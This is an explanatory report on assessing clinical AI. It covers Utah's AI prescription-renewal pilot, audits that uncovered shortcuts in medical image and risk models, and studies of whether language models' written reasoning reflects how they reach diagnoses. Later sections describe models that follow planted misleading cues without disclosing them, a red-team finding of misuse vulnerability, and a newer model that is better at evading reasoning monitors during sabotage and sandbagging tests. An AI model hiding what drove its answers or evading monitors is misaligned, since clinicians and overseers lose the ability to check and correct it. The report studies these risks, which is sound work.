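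The American College of Physicians (2026), a society of internal medicine doctors, made a similar point in a letter to the Board in June. Concordance rates, it wrote, "do not, standing alone, establish that the tool is safe for independent clinical use". It asked for independent, peer-reviewed evidence from representative patients on whether the program misses important problems, contributes to medication errors, wrongly approves or denies refills, or serves some groups worse than others. The College also warned of automation bias among clinicians, and it cited the 9% of renewals that physicians had not approved as a reason to keep physicians involved. The second physician approved most of those renewals, which the state could cite in reply, but those approvals came from the one-sided procedure described above.

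Public Citizen (2026), a consumer group, objected to the phases because physicians review the first cases and then only occasional ones. Mello worries, according to TechTarget, that a vendor may change its program substantially after approval without facing the same scrutiny again. The agreement requires written approval for changes to the proposal. But the proposal already provides for "regular updates" to the program's clinical guidelines and safety settings, and it doesn't require physicians to repeat the 250-patient review after an update.

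### Evidence from outside the concordance rate

According to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's web page *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*, neither the company nor the public had reported a serious safety incident after about three months. This is mildly reassuring, but the state had few ways to hear of one. Harm from an outdated prescription may take months to appear, and the company has to report only the cases it becomes aware of. The doctor who first prescribed the drug may not know about the renewal. Matt Pavelle, Doctronic's other founder, told Managed Healthcare Executive (2026) that the company leaves it to patients to tell their doctors, although it sends the renewal to Surescripts, where a doctor can look it up.

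Doctronic had also used a published scale to rate the danger in each case where a physician disagreed with the program, and it rated none above "minor-to-moderate risk". The state can judge how serious the disagreements were better from these ratings than from a percentage. But the company supplied the ratings itself, and they cover only the problems that its physicians had noticed.

An outside group had meanwhile red teamed the program, which means trying to make it misbehave, and reported that it was potentially vulnerable to deliberate misuse. The Office judged that the program's safeguards substantially limited the risk to typical users and that firm blocks prevented it from dispensing controlled substances. Red teaming finds failures that a review of ordinary patients would almost never contain, since few patients try to deceive the program, but it doesn't measure how often the program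 fails honest patients who forget or misunderstand something.

The state then began an independent evaluation. It lists "third-party validation of reported data" among its improvements to the pilot, which could mean only checking that Doctronic counted its physicians' verdicts correctly. That would verify the 91% and 97% figures without showing whether the renewals were right. If the evaluators instead obtain patients' health records and reassess a sample that includes renewals the physicians agreed with, they could find errors that the program and the physicians shared.

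### The pilot in late 2026

The pilot was still in phase 1 after seven months, according to Fierce Healthcare. Bruce (2026), in *Utah's AI physician experiment expands*, counted it among the state's pilots on 9 October. The 12-month agreement was due to end later that month unless the state extended it. On 4 November, HealthDay's *AI Starts Writing Acne Prescriptions Without A Doctor's Visit In One State* (2026) reported that the state had kept the program after the Board's protest but had dropped two drugs from its list. One was the heart rhythm drug flecainide, which the Office had proposed removing in May. The article did not mention an extension.

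Utah has since approved other pilots with the same general design. August AI's program will renew existing prescriptions, and licensed prescribers will at first review each refill before the patient receives it (Holland & Knight, *Utah Expands AI Sandbox Initiatives With New Healthcare Pilots*, 2026). The company needs regulators' written approval, not just a set number of patients, before it reduces human oversight. Nolla Health's program, unlike Doctronic's, prescribes new treatments, but only acne medicines applied to the skin. Physicians will review the prescriptions for its first 100 patients before they go out, those for the next 400 afterwards, and then at least 10% of prescriptions each month. Nolla met the Medical Licensing Board before the state approved its pilot, and HealthDay reports that a physician chosen by the Board will oversee the reviews.

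## Faults found by looking inside programs

The physicians who reviewed renewals in Utah saw the program's decisions and its conversations with patients. In other medical programs, researchers have examined the formula, the training target or the parts of an image that change the output, and they have found serious faults in programs that had scored well. Usually they also had to run new tests to confirm a suspected fault.

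### A pneumonia model that people could read

In the mid-1990s, a large US project trained programs to predict which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could admit high-risk patients and treat the rest as outpatients. Caruana, Lou and colleagues (2015) recount in *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* that neural networks were the most accurate. On one set of records, a network had an AUC of 0.86, compared with 0.77 for logistic regression, a formula that adds up weighted features.

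The asthma pattern described earlier was found in a different program, which was less accurate than the network but learned readable rules from the same kind of records. In *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, a talk summary from AAAS, Caruana recalls that the researchers asked the project's doctors about the asthma rule, and the doctors attributed it to the treatment those patients had probably received.

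The researchers inferred that the network had learned the same pattern. They knew several ways to correct it for asthma, such as retraining it without asthma patients, but rejected it because they couldn't tell what else it had learned. For example, it might have rated pregnant women as low risk if they too had received aggressive care. The project instead used logistic regression, which had also learned the asthma pattern, but anyone could see the negative weight and change it.

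Two decades later, Caruana and colleagues returned to the records of 14,199 of these patients with a more flexible readable model. It has the form

total score = baseline + f₁(age) + f₂(asthma) + … + f(age, cancer) + …

Each f is a curve or small map that a doctor can read, and the formula 1/(1 + e^(−total)) converts the total to a probability of death. The model's AUC was 0.857, compared with 0.846 for random forests, an opaque method, so the readable model was no less accurate on these records. The curves showed the asthma pattern again. They also showed that chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain lowered the predicted risk, which researchers on the 1990s project had not noticed. Caruana and colleagues suspect the same cause, earlier and more aggressive care, but say that someone should investigate before removing those terms.

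A doctor reading a sample of predictions would probably have missed all three. Suppose asthma subtracts 0.3 from the total score (an invented figure). This lowers a patient's predicted risk from 10% to 7.6%. If asthma should have added 0.3, the right figure is 13%. Few doctors could tell from one patient's chart that 7.6% is too low. Comparing the predictions with the recorded deaths wouldn't help either. Caruana points out in his slides *Friends Dont Let Friends Deploy Black Box Models* (2022) that a model gets a better test score for learning such patterns. Correcting the asthma term may therefore lower the model's score on the old records.

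A reviewer without access to the formula could have found the fault by entering the same patient twice, once with asthma and once without. The model used only 46 features, so she could have tested each in turn. This would be harder with the researchers' second model, which predicts hospital readmission and has more than 4,000 terms. Nobody would carefully check them all, either by reading the formula or by testing inputs. Caruana and colleagues suggest sorting the terms by importance.

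Finding the fault is also not enough to correct it. Setting the asthma term to zero would treat asthma as harmless. Choosing a positive value requires estimating how many asthma patients would have died without intensive care, which the records of patients who received that care don't show.

### A program that predicted cost instead of illness

The asthma fault came from the records, whereas a fault in another program came from the outcome that its developers chose to predict. In *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* (2019), Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues studied a commercial program that helps American health systems choose patients for extra support, such as dedicated nurses and additional appointments. The program doesn't diagnose anyone, but a diagnostic program could have the same fault.

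The health systems wanted to find the patients with the greatest health needs. The program used insurance claims, but not race, to predict how much each patient's care would cost in the following year. Cost partly reflects need, since sicker people generally need more care, but it also depends on whether patients get that care. Among patients with the same number of chronic illnesses, care for Black patients cost an average of $1,801 a year less than care for White patients. Obermeyer and colleagues suggest several reasons, including difficulty getting to appointments, less trust in the health system and worse treatment by doctors.

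A program that predicts cost accurately will therefore tend to give a Black patient a lower score than an equally ill White patient. At the score where patients qualified for the support automatically, Black patients had 4.8 chronic conditions on average and White patients had 3.8.

Testing the program against its own target, the cost of care, would have found little wrong. Among patients in the top 5% of scores, later costs averaged $35,541 for Black patients and $34,059 for White patients. Output review would probably have missed the fault too, because a doctor who reads the charts of high-scoring patients sees that they are ill and agrees that they need help. The patients who lose out have scores just below the threshold, and the pattern appears only in a comparison of many patients from both groups.

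The doctors in the study corrected only a small part of the bias in the scores. If a patient scored in roughly the top half, their doctor was shown some information from the records and asked whether to enrol them. Of those enrolled, 19.2% were Black. Choosing at random among patients with similar scores would have given 18.3%, and choosing the sickest of them would have given 26.9%. Other administrative factors also affected who enrolled, so the 19.2% figure does not reflect the doctors' judgement alone.

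Obermeyer and colleagues measured the disparity by comparing the program's scores with diagnoses and laboratory results, which didn't require looking inside the program. Knowing the target let them explain the disparity and test a remedy. They trained new programs on the same kind of data with different targets and looked at the 3% of patients with the highest scores. Black patients made up 14.1% of this group when the target was total cost and 26.7% when it was the number of active chronic conditions. The manufacturer then repeated the original analysis on 3.7 million patients and found that Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than White patients with the same scores. Changing the target to a mixture of health and cost reduced this excess by 84%, to 7,758.

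Before buying the program, a hospital could have asked the vendor what the score predicts. The answer would have given the hospital a reason to compare cost with illness in its own patients, though the hospital would not have learned the size of the bias from the answer alone.

### X-ray networks that recognised the hospital

An image network has no list of terms to read. Even when its target is exactly what the hospital wants, the way the developers assembled the images can cause a fault. Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, used 158,323 chest X-rays from three American institutions. About 34% of the X-rays from one hospital system showed pneumonia, but only about 1% of those from another. Ranking these two sets of X-rays by hospital alone would give an AUC of 0.861. The researchers also found that a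 network could identify the hospital system from the X-ray more than 99.9% of the time.

DeGrave, Janizek and Lee's audit of COVID-19 programs involved a more extreme case. DeGrave's doctoral dissertation, *Auditing the Reasoning Processes of Medical-Image AI* (2024), gives the details. In the first of their two collections, all the positive X-rays came from publications and websites, and all the negative ones came from a single American hospital. A program could therefore appear to detect COVID-19 by recognizing any difference between the two sources. The table shows each network's results on new X-rays from the sources used in training and on X-rays from elsewhere.

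| Network and training images | AUC, same sources | AUC, other sources |
|---|---|---|
| Pneumonia, two hospital systems pooled | 0.931 | 0.815 |
| COVID-19, first collection | 0.992 | 0.76 |
| COVID-19, second collection (one region) | 0.995 | 0.70 |

Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, so the first COVID-19 network lost about half of its advantage over guessing when it was used on X-rays from other hospitals. This showed that there was a problem but did not identify the cause. The network might not have been at fault, because some patients in the second collection could have tested positive without signs on their X-rays. But when the researchers counted only patients in whom a radiologist had seen signs, the gap in performance remained.

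The researchers then looked for the features the networks used. Heat maps often highlighted the edges of the image and the letters that mark the left or right side of an X-ray. They also trained generative networks to redraw positive X-rays to look negative, and negative ones to look positive. These networks changed the lungs, which suggests that the images contained real signs of disease, but they often changed the side markers and borders too.

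Neither result proved that the markers affected a diagnosis, so the researchers swapped them between a positive and a negative X-ray. Giving the negative image the positive image's marker raised the network's estimated probability of COVID-19 from about one in a million to about 50%. As a control, they swapped random patches of the same size 1,000 times, and very few of these swaps had such a large effect. They confirmed the finding on a random sample of X-rays.

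A radiologist who reviewed the network's diagnoses on the original collection would have agreed with nearly all of them and ignored the markers, as radiologists are trained to do. Testing at another hospital revealed a failure, but one shortcut may have gone undetected. In both COVID-19 collections, men were more likely than women to be positive, and networks could accurately identify a patient's sex from an X-ray, even in the collection they had not trained on. DeGrave therefore thinks the COVID-19 networks probably used sex as a clue, but he did not show this directly. Relying on sex would lower a network's accuracy only at a hospital where the difference in positive rates between men and women was smaller.

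Removing a known shortcut may not help much. When researchers cropped the X-rays to remove the text markers and retrained the networks, accuracy at other hospitals didn't improve. They suspect that the networks switched to other differences between the sources. Using positive and negative X-rays from the same hospitals and period did help, raising the AUC on outside images from 0.70 to 0.80, even though the new collection was only about a twentieth of the size. A clinic can therefore benefit from asking where the diseased and healthy patients in the training data came from.

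Inspecting a program, like reviewing its outputs, can miss a fault if too few cases are examined. Some developers of COVID-19 programs had inspected their own networks and found no shortcuts, but according to DeGrave, they reported heat maps for only one to three X-rays. If a shortcut shows up in the heat maps of a third of all X-rays, there is about a 30% chance that none of three randomly chosen maps will show it.

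### Altered pictures of skin lesions

Heat maps are especially uninformative for photographs of skin. A dermatologist may judge a mole by its colours, its border and the pattern of its pigment, which can all occupy the same part of the picture. For a later audit, DeGrave, Cai and colleagues therefore used counterfactual images, which are versions of a picture altered to change a program's output.

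They studied five programs, including two smartphone apps, on the task of distinguishing melanoma, a dangerous skin cancer, from harmless growths that resemble it. The audit had five steps:

1. For each program, the researchers trained two generative models, one for ordinary photographs and one for dermoscopic images, which doctors take through a magnifying instrument. They trained each model to make a picture that looked realistic, stayed close to the original and moved the program's output in a chosen direction. They also modified an earlier method so that the model would avoid changes that had no effect on the output.
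2. From each original picture, the model made one version that the program considered more benign and one that it considered more malignant. Comparing the two versions with each other, rather than with the original, reduced the risk of mistaking a flaw common to all generated pictures for a clue.
3. The researchers discarded pairs that didn't fall on opposite sides of the program's threshold, or in which dermatologists saw obvious artefacts.
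4. Two dermatologists independently examined the remaining pairs in random order, under blinded conditions. For each pair they said which picture looked more like melanoma and then recorded every feature that differed.
5. The researchers combined the answers from thousands of pictures. If the malignant version usually had darker pigment, for example, they concluded that darker pigment pushed the program towards melanoma.

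The programs used some of the same features as dermatologists, such as pigment patterns in the lesion. They also used features that probably should not matter, including the texture of the surrounding skin and the colour balance of the picture. The programs differed considerably from one another.

Reviewing outputs would be a poor way to discover that a program relies partly on something irrelevant. Suppose an app calls a mole malignant because of both its dark pigment and the warm light in the patient's bathroom. A dermatologist who sees the dark pigment will agree, and the app's answer doesn't show that the light contributed. To find that out, she would have to compare the app's answers for the same mole photographed under two different lamps.

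The audit shows the direction of an effect better than its size. The dermatologists recorded how often a feature differed between the two pictures. That frequency depends partly on how common the feature is and how readily the generative model produces it. The dermatologists could also miss a subtle change that had a large effect on the output. Because a pair may differ in several ways, one pair can't show how much each change contributed. Photographing the same moles under different light would isolate the effect of colour balance.

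*Development and validation of an AI algorithm to generate realistic and meaningful counterfactuals for retinal imaging* (2025) did something similar for the eye with newer image generators. The researchers trained networks to distinguish healthy from diseased retinas, then used them to guide a diffusion model, which builds a picture by gradually removing noise, to add or remove signs of disease in a patient's retinal image. Experts could not distinguish the altered photographs of the retina from real ones, and found clinically meaningful lesions in them. However, they could recognize generated OCT images, which are cross-sections of the retina, as artificial more often than chance.

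These results suggest that the networks responded to real lesions, but they don't rule out a shortcut. The experts judged whether the pictures were realistic and medically meaningful, but a picture with a convincing lesion can also contain a change in brightness that affects the network. The method was meant for training clinicians and explaining disease to patients. Using it to approve a program would require a search for unwanted changes, as in the skin audit.

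### Shortcuts that nobody suspects

In the X-ray audit, the researchers already had a reason to look for differences between hospitals. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, tested what happens when the person reading an explanation doesn't know what to look for. They added artificial signals to training images and confirmed that the resulting networks relied on them, so they knew the right answer in advance. They then tested three kinds of post hoc explanation:

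- feature attribution, which includes heat maps;
- concept activation, which measures how strongly the output depends on a concept that the user names, such as stripes;
- training point ranking, which lists the training images that most influenced an output.

None of the methods was effective at detecting a shortcut when the user did not already know about the signal behind it. They did worst with signals that people can't readily see, such as a slight blur in the background. A normal-looking heat map is therefore weak evidence that a program is sound. Feature attribution also raised false alarms, appearing to show a shortcut in networks that didn't use one, so a suspicious heat map doesn't prove that a program is faulty.

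Concept activation can't reveal a concept that nobody has thought of, because someone has to name the concept first. If a network relies on blur, a heat map may highlight much of the image without showing that blur is the reason.

*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) argues more optimistically that some post hoc explanations may detect unknown shortcuts, and it proposes a way to measure how well different kinds of explanation do this. Even if it is right, a clinic would have trouble using the result. Researchers can train one network with a shortcut and one without, then compare their explanations, but a clinic has only the vendor's program and no version without the shortcut to compare it with.

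*Benchmarking saliency methods for chest X-ray interpretation* (Saporta et al., 2022) compared heat maps from seven methods with outlines that radiologists had drawn around signs of disease. All seven methods located the signs less accurately than a separate group of radiologists did. The gap for the best method was largest when the signs were small or had complex shapes, which is a good reason not to use a heat map to find a small collapsed lung.

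Agreement between a heat map and a radiologist's outline is weak evidence that the map shows what the network used. If a network diagnoses a collapsed lung from the chest drain used to treat it, a faithful map should highlight the drain and so differ from the radiologist's outline. A map that matched the outline would be misleading. Poor agreement can mean that the map misrepresents the network, that the network is relying on the wrong part of the image, or both. To find out which, someone has to change the highlighted part of the image and run the network again.

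### Testing a suspicion

Some investigators have found faults by testing a suspicion, without using an explanation method. DeGrave describes a study of a skin cancer program approved for sale in Europe. Surgeons often mark suspicious moles with violet ink before removing them, so the ink is common in pictures of cancer. The investigators knew about this practice and suspected that the ink might affect the program. They photographed moles before and after marking the skin and found that the ink changed the program's output.

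Inspection is most useful when nobody already suspects a particular feature, because there are too many features to test them all. A reviewer who tested 1,000 features at the usual 5% significance threshold would get about 50 false alarms even if the program used none of them, and her list might still omit a real shortcut. If heat maps highlight chest drains, she can test that one feature properly.

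This is the contrastive testing described earlier, and it can be done with few images. Suppose the clinic digitally erases the drain from 20 X-rays and the pneumothorax program's score falls every time. If a fall were no more likely than a rise, all 20 scores would fall about once in a million tries (0.5^20). The clinic should also erase a patch of the same size elsewhere in each image to check whether the editing itself lowers the score.

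How far the score falls also matters. If erasing the drain lowers a patient's score from 95 to 90, the program still flags the collapsed lung at the threshold of 50. If the score falls to 30, the program would have missed it. The clinic then needs X-rays from new arrivals, with CT scans as the reference standard, to find out how many collapsed lungs the program misses in the patients it will be used on.

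For most clinics, this kind of testing is easier than the inspection that prompts it. The skin audit required ten generative models and full copies of the programs, and the developers of several other well-known programs declined to provide theirs. Obermeyer and colleagues describe their access to a commercial program's data and target as rare. An audit, like a sample of outputs, applies only to the version examined. But a clinic that has found 20 informative pairs can rerun them after every update.

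## Whether a language model's written reasoning shows how it reached a diagnosis

The skin audit needed ten generative models to work out what five image programs based their decisions on. A language model seems to make that effort unnecessary, because it writes out its reasons in words a doctor can read. *Medical reasoning in LLMs*, a study of DeepSeek R1, credits this written reasoning with "a degree of interpretability that is crucial for medical applications". Supervisors similarly judge trainees by asking them to explain a diagnosis.

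The tools that medical schools use to grade a trainee's explanation of a diagnosis are generally based on the assumption that she is giving a meaningful account of her own thinking. Jiang, Ibrahim and Teo (2026) argue in *A rubric landscape for evaluating clinical reasoning in large language models* that this assumption needs testing when a language model writes the explanation. A reviewer should therefore ask whether the reasoning is medically sound and, separately, whether it reflects how the model reached the diagnosis.

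Suppose a language model is given patient A's archive X-ray and writes that the lung has collapsed because its edge is visible short of the chest wall. If the edge is there, the reasoning is sound, but it is still unfaithful if the model based its diagnosis on the chest drain. Another model might write that the lung must have collapsed because the patient has a drain. That is a poor reason, but if it is faithful, the reviewer can learn from it that the model will fail on new arrivals, who don't have a drain yet.

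### Flawed reasons behind right answers

*Hidden flaws behind expert-level accuracy of multimodal GPT-4 vision in medicine* (Jin, Chen and colleagues, 2024) tested the soundness of written reasoning by GPT-4V, an early OpenAI model that could read images. The model answered 207 quiz questions from the *New England Journal of Medicine* (NEJM), each with at least one medical image and five possible answers. For each question, it had to describe the image, recall relevant medical knowledge and reason step by step. Nine physicians from different specialties, who could see the journal's official explanations, graded each part.

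GPT-4V answered 169 questions (81.6%) correctly. The physicians scored 77.8% when they couldn't look anything up. But the physicians found a flaw in at least one part of the model's explanation for about 60 (35.5%) of its correct answers. Descriptions of the image were flawed in 27.2% of correct answers, step-by-step reasoning in 12.4% and medical knowledge in 8.9%. In one case, the model correctly diagnosed malignant syphilis but didn't recognise that two skin lesions, seen from different angles, had the same cause.

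The 35.5% figure includes parts that a physician marked "partially correct", sometimes for missing a minor detail. Only one physician graded each question in the main analysis. A second reviewer graded 34 of the questions, and the two sets of marks agreed only moderately on image descriptions (a kappa of 0.47). GPT-4V is several generations old, so current models may do much better.

Newer tests grade the reasoning in more detail. Jiang and colleagues describe MedR-Bench, which compares models' reasoning on 1,453 patient cases with reasoning drawn from published case reports. The models wrote mostly accurate steps but left out some critical ones. MedThink-Bench has 500 questions for which experts wrote out the reasoning steps. *Automating expert-level medical reasoning evaluation of large language models*, the paper describing it, reports one case in which flawed reasoning led to a correct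 answer and another in which Llama-3.3-70B reasoned partly correctly but got the answer wrong.

A language model grades the answers for MedThink-Bench, and its scores correlate strongly with experts' scores. Strong correlation doesn't show that the scores agree, because a grader that scored every answer 20 points higher than the experts did would still correlate perfectly with them.

Jiang and colleagues also describe a 2026 study in which Rao and colleagues took 21 leading models through 29 standardised cases in stages. The models did best at the final diagnosis and worst at the early stage, when a doctor lists the possible diagnoses. They tended to settle on one diagnosis while several were still plausible. A clinic that reviews only final diagnoses would see only the stage at which these models do best. In another test, models answered 750 questions about how much a new finding should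 change a doctor's opinion, and they chose the most extreme changes too often.

All these tests measure whether the written reasoning is sound, so a model could pass them by reaching the diagnosis in some other way and then writing textbook reasons for it.

### Right answers without the evidence

Researchers can test whether a right answer depends on medical reasoning by changing the question so that a familiar pattern no longer leads to the answer. In *Fidelity of Medical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Bedi, Jiang and colleagues (2025) took 100 multiple-choice questions from MedQA, a standard medical test, and replaced the correct option with "None of the other answers". For example, if the correct option had been "Reassurance", a model that reasons that the patient only needs reassurance should choose the new option. A clinician checked the altered questions, and the test used the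 68 in which the new option was correct.

All six models did worse on the altered questions. DeepSeek-R1 dropped from 92.6% to 83.8%, o3-mini from 95.6% to 79.4%, and Llama-3.3-70B from 80.9% to 42.6%. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 2.0 Flash and GPT-4o lost between 26 and 37 percentage points, but the paper's text and table are inconsistent about how much each lost. DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini, which had the smallest drops, are reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before responding.

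These drops may overstate how much the models relied on patterns. A model can answer an original question by picking the best option, but to choose "None of the other answers" it must rule out every other option. Doctors might also find that harder, but Bedi and colleagues did not test any doctors.

Gu, Fu and colleagues at Microsoft removed or replaced the images in quiz questions from the medical journals NEJM and JAMA (*The Illusion of Readiness*, 2025). The table gives each model's accuracy (%) before and after the change.

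| Model | NEJM, image removed | JAMA, image removed | 175 NEJM questions that need the image, image removed | 40 NEJM questions, image replaced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 80.9 → 67.6 | 86.6 → 82.9 | 66.3 → 37.7 | 83.3 → 51.7 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 80.0 → 65.0 | 84.8 → 74.9 | 67.4 → 37.1 | 80.8 → 47.5 |
| o3 | 80.9 → 67.0 | 84.8 → 82.7 | 61.7 → 37.7 | 76.7 → 52.5 |
| o4-mini | 75.9 → 66.5 | 80.5 → 78.4 | 58.9 → 33.7 | 71.7 → 37.5 |
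| GPT-4o | 66.9 → 37.3 | 69.9 → 68.9 | 46.3 → 3.4 | 36.7 → 41.7 |

Many JAMA questions can be answered from the text alone, and a doctor would use that text too, so a high score without the image isn't always a fault. But clinicians had chosen the 175 NEJM questions because the text was not enough to answer them. Guessing would score 20% on these questions, and four of the models scored between 34% and 38% without the image. GPT-4o scored only 3.4% because it often refused to answer, which is the better response when the evidence is missing.

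The wrong options seem to have helped the models guess. When Gu and colleagues replaced all four wrong options with irrelevant ones from other questions, GPT-5's score without the image fell to 20%. With the image, its score rose from 66.3% to 90.9%, probably because irrelevant options are easy to rule out. The models may also have memorised some answers during training, because many of the questions are publicly available.

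Gu and colleagues replaced each image with one that matched a wrong option, making that option the correct answer. Most models' accuracy fell by 24 to 34 points, though Gu and colleagues acknowledge that some of the new images may have been harder to interpret.

They also read the models' explanations and found that some correct answers were supported with invented evidence, including descriptions of features that were not in the image. In some of their GPT-5 examples, they asked the model for its reasons after it had answered. Those examples show that a model can write a convincing account of an image it never received, but not that it does so whenever it reasons before answering.

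GPT-5 was the newest model in either study, and newer models' scores may drop less on the same tests. But the altered cases in the NOHARM study showed that related weaknesses have persisted. Jiang and colleagues also describe MamaBench, a 2026 test with 217 pairs of cases in maternal and child health. The cases in each pair differ in one finding that changes the correct diagnosis, and a typical error was to stick with the original diagnosis.

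### Planting a hint

A model might rely on something irrelevant and say so in its reasoning, which would let a doctor catch the problem. To find out whether models do this, researchers use a hint test. They plant a cue themselves, so they know which influence to look for:

1. They ask a question without the cue and record the answer.
2. They ask it again with a cue that points to a wrong answer.
3. If the answer changes to the one in the cue, they check whether the reasoning mentions the cue.

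An invented patient has had five days of elated mood, rapid speech and little need for sleep. He is still working, and he had an episode of major depression two years ago. Option A is bipolar II disorder and option B is bipolar I disorder. The correct answer is A, because bipolar I requires a manic episode, which normally means at least seven days of symptoms.

*Untangling the Mechanisms of Misleading Context in Medical Question Answering* (Linzmayer and Elhadad, 2026) uses two kinds of cue, and its examples include one of each that fits this patient. The first is a bare assertion: "The clinical guideline states that the correct answer is B." The second is false evidence, a claim that revised guidelines have reduced the threshold for mania to five days. The table shows some possible results with the bare assertion.

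| Cue | Answer | Model's written reasoning | What the tester learns |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | A | Five days is too short for mania | The model's normal answer |
| Bare assertion | A | Five days is too short for mania | The model resisted the cue |
| Bare assertion | B | The guideline supports B | The model followed the cue and disclosed it |
| Bare assertion | B | Elation, rapid speech and little sleep indicate mania | The model followed the cue and did not disclose it |

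In the last row, a doctor can confirm all three symptoms in the patient's chart. The reasoning doesn't mention the sentence that changed the answer, so she has no reason to suspect the answer unless she remembers the seven-day threshold.

One pair of answers proves little, because a model may answer the same question differently each time. Linzmayer and Elhadad took 444 questions that their smallest model had answered correctly and asked them again without a cue. The model got 20.5% wrong, but it rarely (5.2% of the time) chose the wrong option that the cue would have named. With the bare assertion as the cue, it chose that option 86% of the time, far more than random variation would explain.

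The study tested three models: R1-14B, a small model derived from DeepSeek-R1; gpt-oss-120b, a larger open model from OpenAI; and GPT-5.4, a commercial model whose full reasoning is hidden. The table shows how often each model chose the wrong option across 8,627 questions, and how often its response omitted the cue in a subset of 1,153 questions.

| Model | Wrong option, no cue | Wrong option, false evidence | Wrong option, bare assertion | False evidence not mentioned | Bare assertion not mentioned |
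|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-14B | 12.0% | 62.8% | 73.4% | 10% | 73% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 8.1% | 42.6% | 62.3% | 54% | 93% |
| GPT-5.4 | 5.2% | 21.5% | 48.6% | 52% | 87% |

The bare assertion changed more answers than the false evidence did, and the models mentioned it less often. GPT-5.4 didn't mention the assertion in 87% of its responses, and 61% of those responses chose the wrong option. So on about 53 of every 100 questions, a reader would see a wrong answer and no mention of the sentence that probably caused it. When the cue was false evidence, only 2% of the GPT-5.4 responses that didn't mention it chose the wrong option.

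When the cue was a bare assertion attributed to an authority such as a guideline, GPT-5.4 chose the wrong option 71 percentage points more often than without a cue, compared with only 4 points more often when the assertion was attributed to the patient.

*Faithful or Just Plausible?* (Afolabi, Afolabi and colleagues, 2026) reports a smaller test of three commercial models on 100 MedQA questions. When a hint named a wrong option, GPT-5 chose it 74% of the time, Claude Opus 4.1 80% and Gemini 2.5 Pro 85%. Claude mentioned the hint in about half of these cases, while the other two almost never did. The researchers searched the explanations for set phrases, so they may have missed subtle mentions. Models also often fail to mention hints outside medicine. When Chen and colleagues at Anthropic ran hint tests on general questions in 2025, disclosure rates often stayed below 20%, according to Linzmayer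 and Elhadad.

Following a hint can be reasonable. Developers train these models to follow instructions, and a doctor would also reconsider her diagnosis if a guideline contradicted it. But misleading cues can get into medical records by accident. Linzmayer and Elhadad give the example of a diagnostic error that doctors copy from one progress note to the next until it looks like confirmed history. If a model adopts that diagnosis and justifies it with the patient's symptoms, the doctor may mistake its answer for an independent second opinion.

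### How much an omission matters

Some researchers consider a model's explanation unfaithful if it omits any cue that influenced its answer. Others reply that an explanation can leave out one influence and still describe the rest of the reasoning accurately. Jiang and colleagues prefer to treat faithfulness as a matter of degree. This seems sensible, but a doctor still needs to know about an influence that can reverse the diagnosis.

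Linzmayer and Elhadad also studied how an unmentioned cue takes effect. They used 40 reasoning traces (the working text a reasoning model produces before its response) in which R1-14B had chosen the wrong option without mentioning the cue. They cut each trace off at various points, attached the first part to the same question without the cue, and had the model finish it 30 times. If the model still chose the wrong option, the unfinished reasoning must have been leading it to that option.

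The chance of the wrong answer typically reached one half about a third of the way through the trace when the cue was false evidence, and nearly three-quarters of the way through when it was the bare assertion. The written reasoning therefore influenced the answer in these cases, even though it did not show where the influence came from. But the researchers had no comparable traces from questions without a cue, and a model may commit to an answer late for other reasons.

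Afolabi and colleagues tested whether each stated reason was necessary. They required the models to support every step with a quotation from the question, then blanked out one quotation at a time and asked again. Only about 10% of these changes altered the answer, which they took as likely evidence that the models were rationalising. However, a case often contains several findings that point to the same disease, and a careful doctor wouldn't change her diagnosis because one was missing.

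They also report that blanking out quotations corrected wrong answers at a higher rate than it made right answers wrong. But each model had only 8 to 14 wrong answers, and overall accuracy fell slightly.

Clinicians can also detect unfaithful reasoning without planting anything. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) describes models that give the same answer to logically contradictory questions and argue for it differently each time. A clinic could ask whether patient F's kidney function is worse than patient G's, and then whether G's is worse than F's. If the model answers yes both times with plausible reasons, at least one set of reasons is wrong, and something other than the laboratory values may be producing the answer.

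### Reasoning that is harder to monitor

Better models don't necessarily write more revealing reasoning. *Lie to Me* (2026) cites evidence that reasoning models are substantially more faithful than other models. But it distinguishes faithfulness from monitorability, which is roughly how well someone can detect a problem by reading the reasoning. A model can seem faithful and still be hard to monitor if its written reasoning leaves out key factors.

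OpenAI's *Safety overview* (September 2026) reported that its new model, GPT-6 Astra, was less monitorable than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra was better able to control what it wrote in its reasoning and less likely to include incriminating information. The document published with the model described the change more strongly, as "a substantial decrease", according to The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model*.

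OpenAI's findings come largely from tests in which researchers told the model to evade monitoring, for example while sabotaging a task or deliberately doing badly in an evaluation. These findings are not about diagnosis, and OpenAI also found that Astra was less likely than Sol to violate safety restrictions, so they don't show that Astra hides the basis of its medical answers. But a hospital that upgrades to a newer model can't assume that the new model's reasoning will be easier to check. OpenAI concluded that developers need ways to audit a model besides reading its reasoning.

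Most clinics can't read a model's full reasoning trace because the companies that sell the leading models withhold it, so a doctor sees only the response. In Linzmayer and Elhadad's study, the traces of the two open models failed to mention the cue 2% to 19% of the time, much less often than the responses did.

Linzmayer and Elhadad used a second language model to look for corrupted decisions, meaning ones in which the first model had followed a false cue. Given instructions on what to look for, the second model caught 78% of them from gpt-oss-120b's reasoning traces and wrongly flagged 5% of sound decisions. The best detection rate from responses alone was 32%. The researchers wrote the instructions after studying the same data, so the second model might do worse on new cases.

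Even if the monitor catches 78% of corrupted decisions, most of its alarms could be false. If 100 of 10,000 decisions were corrupted, it would catch 78 of them but also wrongly flag 495 of the 9,900 sound ones, so only about 14% of its alarms would be real.

### What a doctor gains from checking the stated facts

A defender of written reasoning can reply that a doctor doesn't need to know how the model reached its diagnosis. If the model writes that the edge of the lung is visible short of the chest wall, and the doctor looks and sees it there, she has a good reason to diagnose a collapsed lung. It doesn't matter whether the model used the edge or a chest drain, just as a mathematical proof is valid regardless of how its author found it.

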